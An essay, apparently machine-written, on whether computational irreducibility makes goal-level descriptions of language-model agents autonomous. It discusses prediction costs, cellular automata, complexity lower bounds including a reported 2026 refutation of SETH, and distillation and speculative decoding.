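# Computational irreducibility and the autonomy of agent-level descriptions

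## The argument from costly prediction to autonomous agents

An agent-level description describes a system by its goals, beliefs and choices. Philosophers of science and mind ask whether such a description is autonomous, meaning that it still has a standing of its own when people know the system's workings in full mechanical detail. They first asked this about human beings, whose brains consist of cells that obey the laws of chemistry. The question is clearer for computers, because their lowest-level description is complete and open to inspection. It is more pressing for large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and many software agents. Engineers can write down every arithmetical step such a model performs, yet the people who work with one mostly predict its behavior by asking what it is trying to do.

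One argument for the autonomy of agent-level descriptions compares two ways of predicting a model's behaviour. Working it out from the arithmetic seems to take as much computation as running the model, whereas guessing from the model's goals takes a moment. If nobody can reduce the computation that the arithmetic requires, which is roughly what it means to call the model computationally irreducible, then perhaps the description by goals is more than a handy abbreviation, though how much more is disputed.

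### A network as arithmetic

A neural network is a long list of stored numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. Training sets the weights, which usually stay unchanged during use. The input to a language model is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model converts each token into a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies these lists by tables of weights (matrices), applies some simple fixed functions, and passes the result to the next layer, which does much the same with different weights. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes a layer of the standard design, the transformer, as six large matrices. Four belong to attention, the step that brings in information from other tokens, and two belong to a step that processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model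 computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks the next token from those scores. One complete run is called a forward pass. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 passes, each with the newest token added to the input.

The procedure is precisely defined. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran several models repeatedly on graphics processors and got outputs identical to the last bit, as long as the hardware, software, number format, division of work among processors and number of requests in the batch stayed the same. The few exceptions came from routines that add up partial results in whatever order they arrive. Software often picks the next token by a random draw among the likelier ones, but anyone who also has the random numbers can repeat the draw. Low-level prediction, which means deriving what a system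 will do from its basic operations, is therefore possible for a network, though it takes considerable computation.

The price is easy to estimate. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, so a forward pass costs about two operations per weight. Cankaya uses the same rule, in the form

operations ≈ 2 × N × T

where N is the number of weights active for each token and T is the number of tokens. Take a model of 100 billion weights and assume that it is dense, meaning that every weight is active for every token. (Most leading models are not dense. They are "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their weights on any one token, and for them N is the active part.) One token then costs 2 × 10¹¹ operations, and a 1,000-token answer costs 2 × 10¹⁴. A person who did one operation a second, without sleep or error, would need some six million years.

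That estimate is somewhat low because it leaves out the computation needed to process the prompt and the part of attention that multiplies the numbers for different tokens with one another. This part of attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. Cankaya estimates that it matches the token-by-token computation once the text has about three times as many tokens as each token's internal list has numbers. For lists of 4,000 numbers, that is about 12,000 tokens, so the omission is small for a 1,000-token answer to a short prompt.

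The figure of six million years assumes a person working with a pencil. A current server processor, at the peak speed Cankaya gives, does about 27 trillion operations a second and would finish the same 2 × 10¹⁴ operations in seven or eight seconds. The number of operations is the same in both cases, and only the predictor's resources differ.

### The same system described by its goals

Suppose this model runs as a booking agent. A user has asked for the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday, and the model can search airline sites. Someone who has never seen its weights can predict its behavior in one line: "It wants the cheapest flight, so it will compare prices." This is a goal-level prediction. It rests on an agent-level description, which attributes goals, beliefs and choices to the system.

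The classic account of such forecasts is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which distinguishes three "stances" from which a person playing chess against a computer might predict its moves. From the physical stance, the player traces the electrical events through the machine, which would be "a pointless and herculean labor" but would work in principle. From the design stance, the player follows the program, assuming that every part works as designed. From the intentional stance, the player treats the machine as having certain information and goals, and asks what the most reasonable move would be. Dennett judged that the best chess programs of the day were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. For those machines, he wrote, intentional prediction "works when no other sort of prediction of their behavior is manageable."

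Dennett acknowledged that predicting a system from its goals requires assumptions about those goals, the system's constraints and the information it has, and that a flaw in the system's design can defeat the forecast without warning. In the flight case, the forecaster assumes that the model has taken the user's request as its goal, has the information that fares differ from site to site, and is competent enough to act on it. The forecast also predicts much less than the calculation. The two hundred trillion operations give every token of the answer in order, while the one-line forecast gives only a kind of action and leaves open which site comes first and how the model will word its reply. So the forecast takes less computation partly because it predicts less.

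### Dependence, and what autonomy adds to it

Both descriptions are of the same system, and almost everyone in the debate accepts that the model's goals depend on its arithmetic. Philosophers describe this dependence in terms of supervenience, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up in the slogan "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference." If goals supervene on arithmetic, two runs with identical weights, inputs and operations could not differ in what the model was trying to do.

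The condition holds in only one direction, so Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, suggests reading such claims with a silent "and not vice versa" at the end. Two people might feel the same pain while their brain chemistry differs, and two networks with different weights might likewise both have the goal of finding the cheapest flight. Bennett also warns that the lower level sometimes has to include more than the thing itself. Whether a piece of paper is a dollar bill depends on who printed it and where, even if its ink marks are perfect. For the booking agent, the lower level must include at least the prompt and the web pages used in the calculation, and some philosophers would add whatever facts about the world make "Lisbon" refer to Lisbon. Supervenience is a pattern of covariation and does not explain why that pattern holds. Knowing that goals never vary without the arithmetic varying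 also does not settle whether we could stop talking about goals without losing anything.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, emergence in general combines dependence with autonomy. A tornado depends on the dust, debris and smaller particles that make it up, yet a person can understand tornadoes rather well without knowing any particle physics. Philosophers differ on what this autonomy consists in. Some point out that many different underlying arrangements can realise the same higher-level property, and others that the higher-level property makes a distinctive difference to what happens next. The argument from costly prediction depends on another distinction, which the philosopher Mark Bedau draws in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, between merely epistemological autonomy and ontological autonomy.

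A description has epistemic autonomy when it is indispensable to some class of predictors or explainers, and the definition is incomplete until we name the class. A travel company that has only a notepad to predict what its booking agents will do next week needs to describe them by their goals. A predictor with a server, a copy of the agents' weights and the same inputs can compute a single answer in seconds. Epistemic autonomy can therefore hold for one predictor and fail for another, and better equipment can end it.

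A description has ontological autonomy when it picks out structure that exists regardless of what any predictor can do. The usual test is to imagine Laplace's demon, a predictor that knows every detail and every law and has no limit on calculation. The demon can predict each token of the booking agent's answer without considering flights or prices. If the agent-level description has ontological autonomy, a demon that never used it would still have missed something about the system.

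A high-level property can be ontologically autonomous in this sense and still depend on the arithmetic. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, reserves "strong emergence" for high-level truths that nobody could deduce from the low-level ones even in principle, and thinks that consciousness is the only clear case. The outputs of a network do follow from its weights and inputs, so the dispute is about the milder cases, where the high-level facts follow from the low-level ones but are hard to foresee. In a 1990 note attached to the same text, Chalmers leaned towards an epistemic view of these cases, calling emergence "a psychological property" that depends in part on what a given observer finds interesting and difficult to deduce. Bedau counts a large-scale property as weakly emergent when it follows from the small-scale facts only by simulation, and thinks that some such properties are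 ontologically autonomous.

"Autonomy" also has a more familiar sense, an agent's self-government. Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, uses the word this way, for a system's ability to regulate itself and pursue objectives, and argues that any system with this ability must be unpredictable from outside. The autonomy defined above is instead a relation between a description and a more detailed one. One kind of autonomy can easily occur without the other. For example, a description of tornadoes may be autonomous from particle physics although tornadoes do not govern themselves. Contrary to Azadi, List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, maintains that an agent can choose and control its actions while remaining predictable, for instance because it chooses for intelligible reasons. Even a sound proof that the description of a network as an agent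 is autonomous would not by itself show that the network is an autonomous agent.

### The premises and the two conclusions

With these terms in place the argument is short.

(P1) Low-level prediction of the system costs about as much as running the system.

(P2) Goal-level prediction of the system is cheap and often right.

(P3) A description that predicts what no cheaper low-level derivation can predict is autonomous.

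So the agent-level description of the system is autonomous.

P1 is a claim about computation. The obvious method takes the 2 × 10¹⁴ operations counted above, and P1 adds that no essentially shorter method exists. P2 is an empirical claim about how often forecasts from goals come true, and over what range of behaviour. P3 is philosophical. It draws a conclusion about the standing of a description from a fact about how much computation prediction takes. "Cheaper" in P3 means taking less computation than running the system, so the idea is that no calculation short of the whole run predicts what the goals predict. Dennett's chess computer is an early instance of P1 and P2 together, but Dennett did not go on to claim anything like P3. He called the choice to adopt the intentional stance pragmatic, "not intrinsically right or wrong."

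A reader who accepts all three premises may draw either of two conclusions, because "autonomous" can have either of the two senses just defined.

(C1) The epistemic conclusion: the agent-level description is indispensable to predictors who cannot afford to run the system.

(C2) The ontological conclusion: the system has a structure of goals and choices that is there whatever any predictor can afford.

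List describes a similar choice. If being an agent is just being interpretable as one, agency seems to depend largely on the observer. List favours a more realist view, on which the success of explanations by goals is evidence that a system really is an agent, much as the success of explanations by gravity is evidence that gravity exists. List compares this evidence to a driving licence, which indicates that its holder can drive but is not the ability itself.

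The two conclusions can be very similar in practice. In 2025 the philosopher and psychology researcher Frank Martela, drawing on Dennett and List, examined two agents built on language models, one of which plays the video game Minecraft. He concluded that they meet three conditions of free will: goal-directed agency, genuine choice and control over their actions. His reason, quoted in The Debrief, was that to understand such agents and predict their behaviour, "we need to assume they have free will." That claim is about what predictors need, which is close to C1. Aalto University's headline, *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, is about the systems themselves, which is close to C2. The two claims differ little under Martela's functional notion of free will, but they would differ a great deal under a more demanding one.

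The difference matters because a predictor with enough computing power could stop referring to a system's goals and lose nothing if only C1 is true, but would leave out a fact about the system if C2 is true.

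## What computational irreducibility means

Premise P1 fails if a network's long calculation can be replaced by a short one, as many long calculations can. A person who adds the numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time does 999 additions, while 1,000 × 1,001 ÷ 2 gives the same total at once. A process with no such shortcut is computationally irreducible. The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the idea in the 1980s, in work on programs far simpler than a neural network. Since then people have defined "no shortcut" precisely in several ways that are not equivalent, and some of these definitions imply much less about prediction than the phrase suggests.

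### Cellular automata and Wolfram's claim

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black or white, that changes in steps. At each step, a cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells in two colours form eight possible patterns, and a rule assigns black or white to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255 by reading the eight results as a binary number, with 1 for black. Anyone can run an automaton on squared paper by colouring one row, applying the rule to get the row beneath, and repeating.

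Some systems can be predicted without simulating every step. The cellular automaton Rule 254, started from one black cell, produces a growing black triangle, and a formula gives the position of an idealised planet without tracing every orbit. In papers from 1984 and 1985, Wolfram conjectured that many systems have no such shortcut. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he wrote that predicting such a system takes "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself."

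The argument for the conjecture is that a predictor can take a shortcut only if it computes in a more sophisticated way than the system does. Some systems are universal, meaning that with the right starting state they can carry out any computation that any computer can, so no predictor is more sophisticated than they are. Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence, also a conjecture, extends this point to almost every process whose behaviour is not obviously simple. According to Tabatabaei Ghomi's *Setting the Demons Loose* (2022), the part of the principle that matters for irreducibility is the claim that any process is universal unless it settles into a constant or oscillating pattern. Wolfram applies the idea to nature in general, including the brain, and bases an account of free will on it.

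There is some evidence for the principle, since very simple systems have turned out to be universal. Matthew Cook proved that rule 110 is universal. In 2007 Alex Smith won the Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize for proving the same of a Turing machine (an idealised computer with an endless tape) that has two internal states and three colours. But universality is not the same as irreducibility. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) concedes that universality guarantees only that some starting state reproduces a given computation. It implies nothing about any particular starting state, or about how long a particular result takes to compute.

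### A rule with a shortcut and a rule without a known one

Under rule 90, a cell turns black when exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Starting from one black cell, this produces an intricate pattern of nested triangles, but a direct calculation gives the colour of any single cell without computing the earlier rows.

Each black cell passes its colour down to the left and down to the right, and two blacks that arrive at the same cell cancel. So a cell is black when the number of downward routes to it from the original cell is odd. A route of t steps that goes right k times goes left t − k times, and ends at position

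x = k − (t − k), which gives k = (t + x) / 2.

If k is not a whole number, no route reaches the cell and it is white. Otherwise the number of routes is the binomial coefficient "t choose k", the number of ways to choose which k of the t steps go right. By a theorem of Édouard Lucas, this number is odd exactly when t has a 1 in every binary position where k has one, or equivalently, when k and t − k have no 1 in the same binary position. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (Nersissian, 2026) uses the theorem for related problems.

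Take the cell 24 places to the right of the centre at step 1,000. Here k is 512 and t − k is 488:

512 = 1000000000
488 = 0111101000

No column holds two 1s, so the cell is black. Two places to the left, k is 511 and t − k is 489, which have several 1s in common, so that cell is white. Each answer takes ten comparisons of binary digits. Finding the cell at x = 24 by simulation would mean filling in every cell on the routes to it from the start, which is 513 × 489, or about 250,000 cells. The difference grows quickly with the number of steps. According to Wolfram's book, 20 steps of work are enough to find the result of a million steps of evolution in automata of this nested kind, because 1,000,000 has 20 binary digits.

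Rule 30's formula looks no more complicated. If black is 1 and white is 0, and p, q and r are the left neighbour, the cell itself and the right neighbour, the cell's new colour is the remainder when p + q + r + qr is divided by 2. Without the qr term this would be rule 150, whose pattern can be worked out completely with ordinary algebra. For instance, in the column next to the centre, the nth cell (counting the starting row as the first) is black exactly when n in binary ends in an odd number of zeros. With the qr term, the centre column looks random. It passed every statistical test that Wolfram tried, and attempts to train a neural network to predict it failed.

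In 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about that column. The first is whether it ever starts to repeat, which it does not in its first billion steps. The second is whether black and white cells occur equally often in the long run. The third, which concerns irreducibility, is whether finding the nth cell takes effort at least proportional to n. Direct simulation takes on the order of n² cell updates, and no known method takes effort that grows more slowly than n.

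Nobody has proved that none exists, either. The proven lower bound is hardly more than the time it takes to read the digits of n, and Wolfram notes that almost all known lower bounds for particular computations are that weak.

Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns of rule 30 can both become periodic. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) rules out a centre column that keeps one colour when the starting row has finitely many black cells. Under rule 90, by contrast, the centre cell stays white for ever if the starting row has two black cells, one on each side of it, because its two neighbours always match.

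### What "no closed formula" leaves open

People often explain irreducibility as the absence of a formula that gives step n directly. Zwirn (2023) points out in *Explaining Emergence* that this means little until someone specifies which operations a formula may use. Wolfram accepts that some formula for an automaton's outcome can always be built, but asks that it be simple and easy to evaluate.

Even with that repair, the lack of a formula would not rule out a much faster computation. Tabatabaei Ghomi's example is a population of bacteria that doubles every generation. Counting each new bacterium takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions to reach generation n, while doubling the total once per generation takes n steps. Repeated squaring, the shortcut that goes with the formula 2ⁿ, takes a number of steps that grows only logarithmically with n. If no formula existed, doubling would still take far fewer steps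 than counting, even though it computes the total for every generation.

Rule 30 has formulas for part of its pattern. Nersissian gives one for the eighth diagonal in from the right-hand edge, where the colours repeat every 32 steps and three tests on digits, of the kind used for rule 90, give the colour of any cell. But each diagonal needs its own formula, and the period of the mth diagonal is at least about m/2. The centre cell of step n lies on diagonal n + 1, so every new centre cell requires a new formula. Nersissian therefore distinguishes the computation needed to evaluate a formula from the computation needed to find it. The existence or absence of a formula does not by itself show how much computation prediction takes.

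### Undecidable questions about the long run

Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the computation will ever stop. The result carries over to universal automata such as John Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, so no method can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. Tabatabaei Ghomi regards this undecidability as the reading of computational irreducibility closest to what Wolfram wrote.

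Even Laplace's demon could not answer an undecidable question for every starting state if it had to follow a single finite procedure. But undecidability applies to questions about an unlimited future, and many separate methods may each settle a large class of starting states. What the row will look like after 1,000 steps is always decidable, because anyone can run 1,000 steps.

Undecidability does not imply that running a system is the most efficient way to predict its state. Imagine a universal machine that idles between its working steps, for one tick after the first step, two after the second, four after the third, and so on. After a million ticks it has done only about 20 working steps, so a predictor that skips the idling can find its state at any moment with very little computation. Whether the machine will ever stop is still undecidable.

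Azadi misses this gap. Azadi defines a system as irreducible if, from almost all starting states, predicting it t steps ahead takes time at least proportional to t, and then tries to derive irreducibility from undecidability. To do this, Azadi picks out individual starting states for which a question is "undecidable". No such states exist, because undecidability is a property of an infinite family of questions. For any one state the answer is either yes or no, so either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" answers the question correctly.

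### Zwirn and Delahaye's definition

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, try to define what Wolfram seems to have meant by computational irreducibility. They write f(n) for the state of a system after n steps. A definition that required every computation of f(n) to pass through f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n − 1) would be too strict, because a program could compute slightly altered versions of all those states and correct the last one at the end, and nobody would call this a shortcut.

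A function f is computationally irreducible if every program that computes f(n) for all n is an approximation of the step-by-step simulation. A program is an approximation if, on its way to f(n), it produces data r₁, r₂ and so on, and one fixed procedure can turn each rᵢ into f(i) in much less time than an average step of the simulation takes. So if f is irreducible, any program that computes f(n) must also produce data from which each earlier value of f can be quickly recovered.

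From this they prove that no program can beat the most efficient step-by-step simulation by more than a constant factor. Any program that computes f is, by the definition, an approximation, so we can add a routine that translates each rᵢ into f(i) and records it. The n translations together take far less time than the simulation, so the enlarged program is about as fast as the original. But the enlarged program lists every state in order, so it is itself a step-by-step simulation and cannot be faster than the most efficient one. The original program can therefore be faster than that simulation by at most a constant factor.

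The theorem applies only to functions that satisfy the definition, and Zwirn describes the existence of even one such function as an open mathematical problem. The candidates that Zwirn and Delahaye list include rules 30 and 110, 2ⁿ written in decimal, n! and the nth prime number, but the last three look like mistakes. Repeated squaring reaches 2ⁿ through a few smaller powers, which takes far less computation than writing out all n of them, and a similar grouping of factors speeds up n!. Mathematicians can also find the nth prime without listing all the earlier ones, because they can count the primes below a number without listing them. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, concedes the point for powers of 3 and proposes better candidates, such as the number of the first n Game of Life patterns that are still alive after n steps.

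The 2013 paper also weakens the definition so that near-copies are necessary only for infinitely many n. It does this to cover functions that alternate between a hard-to-compute value and 1. Such a function still seems irreducible as a whole, even though every second value is trivial to compute.

The definition also ignores constant factors. Theorists have good reason to do this, since a Turing machine with a larger alphabet can do the work of several steps in one, but it means that a predictor a thousand times faster than the system would not count as a shortcut. Tabatabaei Ghomi uses cases like this to make a general objection to theories that base emergence on irreducibility.

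### Hard problems in the technical sense

Complexity theory, the study of how the computing resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, offers two further readings of computational irreducibility. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time no greater than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. Whether any NP-hard problem has such a method is the open question of whether P equals NP.

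Running an automaton forwards for n steps from a row of n cells takes about n² updates. This is polynomial, so it does not fit the view of some authors that irreducibility is the NP-hardness of prediction. That kind of hardness appears in the reverse question of whether any starting row leads to a given final row. There may be 2ⁿ candidates to try, and Wolfram notes that for some automata the question is among the hardest in NP, though nobody knows whether rule 30 is one of them. For a language model, the reverse question would be to find a prompt that produces a given answer. That may be very hard, while finding the model's answer to a given prompt only requires running it. NP-hardness also applies to exact solutions, and fast methods often find good approximate ones.

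P-completeness does concern the forward direction. A problem is P-complete if it can be solved in polynomial time and every other such problem can be translated into it with little computation. If many processors working in parallel could solve a P-complete problem in a very short time (a power of the logarithm of its size), they could do the same for every problem in P. Most theorists doubt this is possible, but nobody has disproved it. In 2006, Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that predicting rule 110 is P-complete, by showing that rule 110 can imitate any Turing machine with only a polynomial slowdown. Cook's original construction had allowed for an exponential one.

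Their result is strong evidence that the steps of rule 110 depend on one another in a way that extra processors cannot remove. It does not establish how many operations are needed in total, since a method that replaced n² updates with n sequential operations would be compatible with P-completeness. The result also concerns the problem of predicting rule 110 from any starting row, including rows specially engineered to make the automaton act as a computer, and does not show what happens from a single black cell. Finally, it applies to the row in full detail, whereas some coarse descriptions of rule 110, which merge blocks of cells into one, follow a trivially simple rule.

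### Why no predictor beats every program

The time hierarchy theorem limits computational shortcuts without relying on any unproved assumption. It shows that, given enough extra time, programs can solve problems that no program can solve within the original time limit. Zwirn and Delahaye give the example that some tasks can be done in n² log² n steps but not in any fixed multiple of n² steps. The proof constructs a program whose output differs from that of each faster program on at least one input.

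1. A program is a text. Blanks added at the end do not change what it does, so every program has versions of any greater length.
2. Let D be the following program. Given a text of length n, D treats the text as a program and runs it on that same text, stopping after n² log² n of D's own steps. If the program answers yes within the limit, D answers no. If it answers no, D answers yes. If time runs out, D answers no.
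3. D always finishes within about n² log² n steps, because of the limit.
4. Suppose that a faster program R gives the same answer as D on every text, in at most c × n² steps for some constant c.
5. Give D a long version of R as its text. Running another program step by step costs D an extra factor that grows like log n. The whole imitation therefore needs some constant times n² log n steps, which is less than n² log² n once the text is long enough. D reaches the end of R's run and gives the opposite answer.
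6. R and D now disagree about that text, contrary to the assumption in step 4. So R does not exist.

A general predictor would take any program and any input and return the program's answer in much less time than the program needs. It would give D's answers in about n² steps. That would make it the program R, which does not exist, so no general predictor can exist either. Zwirn and Delahaye conclude that nobody can speed up a universal machine by more than a factor of about log² n.

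D is hard to predict because its author built it to be, so the argument does not show that any other given program is hard to predict. Rule 90, for example, has a shortcut, which the theorem allows because a predictor for rule 90 alone need not work for D. Showing that rule 30 or a particular network has no shortcut would require a proof about that system.

The theorem does limit prediction of rule 110 when the starting row can be any row with a finite description. Because rule 110 can simulate D with a polynomial slowdown, no method can predict every such row t steps ahead in time polynomial in the number of digits of t and the length of the description. Rule 90 has such a method, so the difference between the two rules over all such rows is proved. The difference between rule 90 and rule 30, each started from one black cell, is still a conjecture.

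### Finite systems and finite runs

The principle of computational equivalence is also unproved, as is the irreducibility of rule 110 in Zwirn and Delahaye's sense. Inferring a problem's actual running time from NP-hardness or P-completeness depends on unproved assumptions about those complexity classes. Even if theorists proved all of these, the results would not apply directly to a network that writes one answer, because they describe what happens as n grows without limit.

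Zwirn and Delahaye observe that for a single finite output d, the fastest program is always something like "print d". People use the same idea whenever they store results. Wolfram has published the first billion cells of rule 30's centre column in a file of only 125 megabytes, and anyone who has it can look up the millionth cell almost immediately. Someone had to do the long computation once, but every later prediction within that range takes little computation, whether or not rule 30 is irreducible.

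A deterministic system with finitely many states eventually repeats itself if it runs without outside input. On a ring of n cells, rule 30 has 2ⁿ possible rows and must return to an earlier one within that many steps, so a predictor who knew the whole cycle could jump ahead to any later step. Strictly speaking, every such system is therefore reducible in the long run. This is little practical help when the system is large. Wolfram finds that the periods for small rings grow roughly like 2 to the power 0.63n, and on a ring of 1,000 cells that trend would give a period of about 10¹⁹⁰ steps.

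For a finite system and a finite run, a useful claim of irreducibility has to limit the predictor's size as well as its speed. The claim would be roughly that no program below a certain length gives the system's outputs, over a stated range of inputs, in substantially fewer operations than the system itself uses. This excludes a giant table of answers because it is too long, and a slow simulation because it uses too many operations. P1 needs a claim of this form about networks. None of the theorems establishes one, because a trained network is a single given program with a bounded input, so the case for P1 has to come from the results of attempts to build smaller and faster predictors of the network.

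## Whether a neural network can be predicted for less than it costs to run

How much computation a prediction takes depends on what the predictor has to get right. Someone watching the booking agent might want to predict its answer to one request token for token, or only closely enough to name the right flight. An airline might care only about averages, such as how often the agent books the wrong date across a million requests. The agent's owner might want to know where it will end up after a week in which each output becomes part of the next input. P1 fares differently on these four tasks.

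### Every token of one answer

A method that can predict a network's output for any setting of its weights has to read all of them, because changing a single weight can change the output. A forward pass on one token takes about two operations per weight, so no such method can predict that token with much less work.

This argument does not cover a predictor built for one particular network. Its builder can study the weights for months beforehand and may find that parts of the calculation make no difference or can be merged. Nobody knows a general way to remove most of a large model's operations without changing any of its outputs, but nobody can prove that this is impossible for a given trained network.

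Such a proof would be a lower bound on the size of a circuit, since a network with a limited input length is a fixed arrangement of elementary operations. Theorists are very far from proving bounds of the required size. Nobody has shown that any function in NP needs circuits that grow faster than in proportion to the input's length (Chukhin 2026, *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*). A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of about 130,000 carries 17,000 bits, so a bound that was a small multiple of the input's length would be perhaps 100,000 elementary operations. The model of 100 billion weights does 2 × 10¹⁴ to process that prompt. P1's claim for a single exact output rests on the failure to find a shortcut, and mathematics is unlikely to settle it soon.

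### Attention after the fall of SETH

Theorists did have conditional lower bounds for one part of the forward pass, attention. The standard method compares every pair of tokens, so the work for T tokens grows like T². Several proofs showed that no method could be essentially faster in the worst case if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) was true, but SETH turned out to be false in October 2026.

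The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is about the difficulty of k-SAT, a problem in logic. A k-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with up to k alternatives, such as "x₁ is true or x₅ is false". The task is to decide whether some setting of the n variables satisfies every clause. Trying all the settings takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that the exponent must grow in proportion to n even for k = 3. SETH is the conjecture that the smallest achievable exponent approaches n as k grows.

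A problem called orthogonal vectors connects formulas to attention. Given two lists of N rows of bits, the task is to decide whether some row from one list and some row from the other have no 1 in the same position. A formula with n variables can be turned into this problem by splitting the variables into two halves and listing all 2^(n/2) settings of each half. Each setting gets a row with one bit per clause, which is 1 if the setting leaves that clause unsatisfied. Two settings, one from each half, together satisfy every clause if their rows share no 1. Checking all pairs takes about N² = 2ⁿ comparisons, so a method that took only N^1.9 steps would solve the formula in about 2^(0.95n) steps.

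A fast attention method could be used to find such a pair quickly. Attention gives each token a weighted average of numbers stored with the other tokens, where each weight is proportional to e raised to a score. Let the rows of one list be the tokens that receive averages, and the rows of the other be the tokens averaged over. Let the score for two rows be −C times the number of positions where both have a 1. Store the number 1 with every token averaged over, and add one extra token that always scores −C/2 and stores 0. If a row in the first list shares no 1 with some row in the second, that second row scores 0 and the average is close to 1. Otherwise every ordinary token scores −C or less, so the extra token has most of the weight and the average is close to 0. If C is four times the natural logarithm of N, the two cases are far enough apart that a rough value of the average distinguishes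 them. So even an approximate attention method would solve the orthogonal vectors problem in about the time it takes to run.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that refuted both hypotheses, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. For every fixed k, according to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, these algorithms count the satisfying settings in

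2^O(n log log n / √(log n)) steps,

where the O hides a constant factor. The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, although it does so extremely slowly.

The argument from orthogonal vectors to attention does not use SETH, so it still stands if exhaustive search is essentially the best method for orthogonal vectors, which is an open conjecture. SETH implies this conjecture, but the conjecture could be true even if SETH is false, and Chukhin reports that nobody knows how to turn the new algorithms into a fast method for orthogonal vectors. For rows of c log N bits, the best existing method takes slightly less than N² time, and the saving shrinks towards nothing as c grows.

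A hypothesis about formulas also still supports a weaker version. The new algorithms need a fixed limit on clause length, and Brunner and colleagues point out that without one, it remains open whether any method beats 2ⁿ by a constant factor in the exponent. The conversion into rows works for clauses of any length, so if no such method exists, no method can solve orthogonal vectors in N^1.9 steps times a fixed power of the row length. The same bound then applies to attention over long rows.

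Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. It rules out only algorithms that solve satisfiability in about 2^(n^c) steps for some c below 1. They show that many bounds that relied on ETH still hold under this hypothesis, with a slightly smaller exponent. But it is too weak to rule out fast algorithms for attention, because it allows satisfiability to be solved in 2^(0.95n) steps, and a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would imply nothing stronger. Chukhin has unconditional lower bounds close to N² for orthogonal vectors, but they apply only to circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates, not to general computers. Open conjectures of this sort also look less safe than they did a year ago, because the conjecture that finding three numbers in a list that sum to zero takes essentially quadratic time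 was refuted in the same month as SETH.

Losing a lower bound does not provide a fast algorithm. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameter choices the input size at which the algorithm first does anything other than exhaustive search. Even for the faster version of the algorithm, the formula must have at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, too many for any computer to store. The refutation changed what theorists can prove about the limit of very large inputs, but it did not make any practical calculation faster.

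Even a secure bound on attention would support only a small part of P1. It would apply to the hardest texts, which might not resemble a request for a flight, and only to the comparisons between tokens. For a 1,000-token text with a list of 4,000 numbers per token, those comparisons take less than a tenth as much computation as multiplying each token's list by the weights, and there is no comparable bound for that multiplication.

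### How far a smaller model gets

Someone who does not need an exact prediction can train a smaller network to imitate the large one, a method called distillation. Engineers run the large model on many prompts, record the text it produces or the probabilities it assigns to each token, and adjust the small model's weights until its outputs are similar. A small model with a tenth as many active weights does about a tenth of the operations per token. The recording and training take a great deal of computation but happen only once, so distillation saves computation overall for anyone who wants many predictions.

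Speculative decoding uses a small model in a different way, to speed up the large one without changing its answers. The small model drafts the next few tokens, say four. The large model then processes the whole draft in a single pass, which shows at each position what it would have chosen itself. The software keeps the draft up to the first disagreement, puts the large model's own token there, and starts again. If both models always pick their likeliest token, the result is what the large model would have written alone. (When tokens are drawn at random, a more elaborate acceptance rule keeps the probabilities right.)

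Suppose the large model accepts each drafted token with probability a, independently of the others, and that each draft has g tokens. The average number of tokens gained per pass of the large model is

1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a).

With a = 0.8 and g = 4 this comes to about 3.4, and with a = 0.5 to about 1.9. Speculative decoding is faster because a processor that generates one token at a time spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, and can process five tokens together almost as quickly as one. But with a = 0.8 the large model processes five positions to produce about 3.4 tokens, so it does about 50% more operations than it would alone, and the small model's operations add to that. Speculative decoding is therefore not a shortcut if cost means operations, as in P1.

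The acceptance rate still measures how often a far smaller calculation produces the same next token as the large model. It varies with the text and the pair of models. Some tokens are easy to predict, such as the end of a familiar name or a closing bracket, while others depend on most of what the large model has learned.

A small model can match a large one on most single tokens and still be unlikely to reproduce a whole answer. If it matched 95 per cent of tokens, the first mismatch would come after about 19 tokens on average, and the chance of matching an entire 1,000-token answer would be about 5 × 10⁻²³. At 99.9 per cent, the chance would still be only 37 per cent. These figures assume that mismatches are independent, which they are not, but they are a reasonable guide to how quickly exact agreement disappears.

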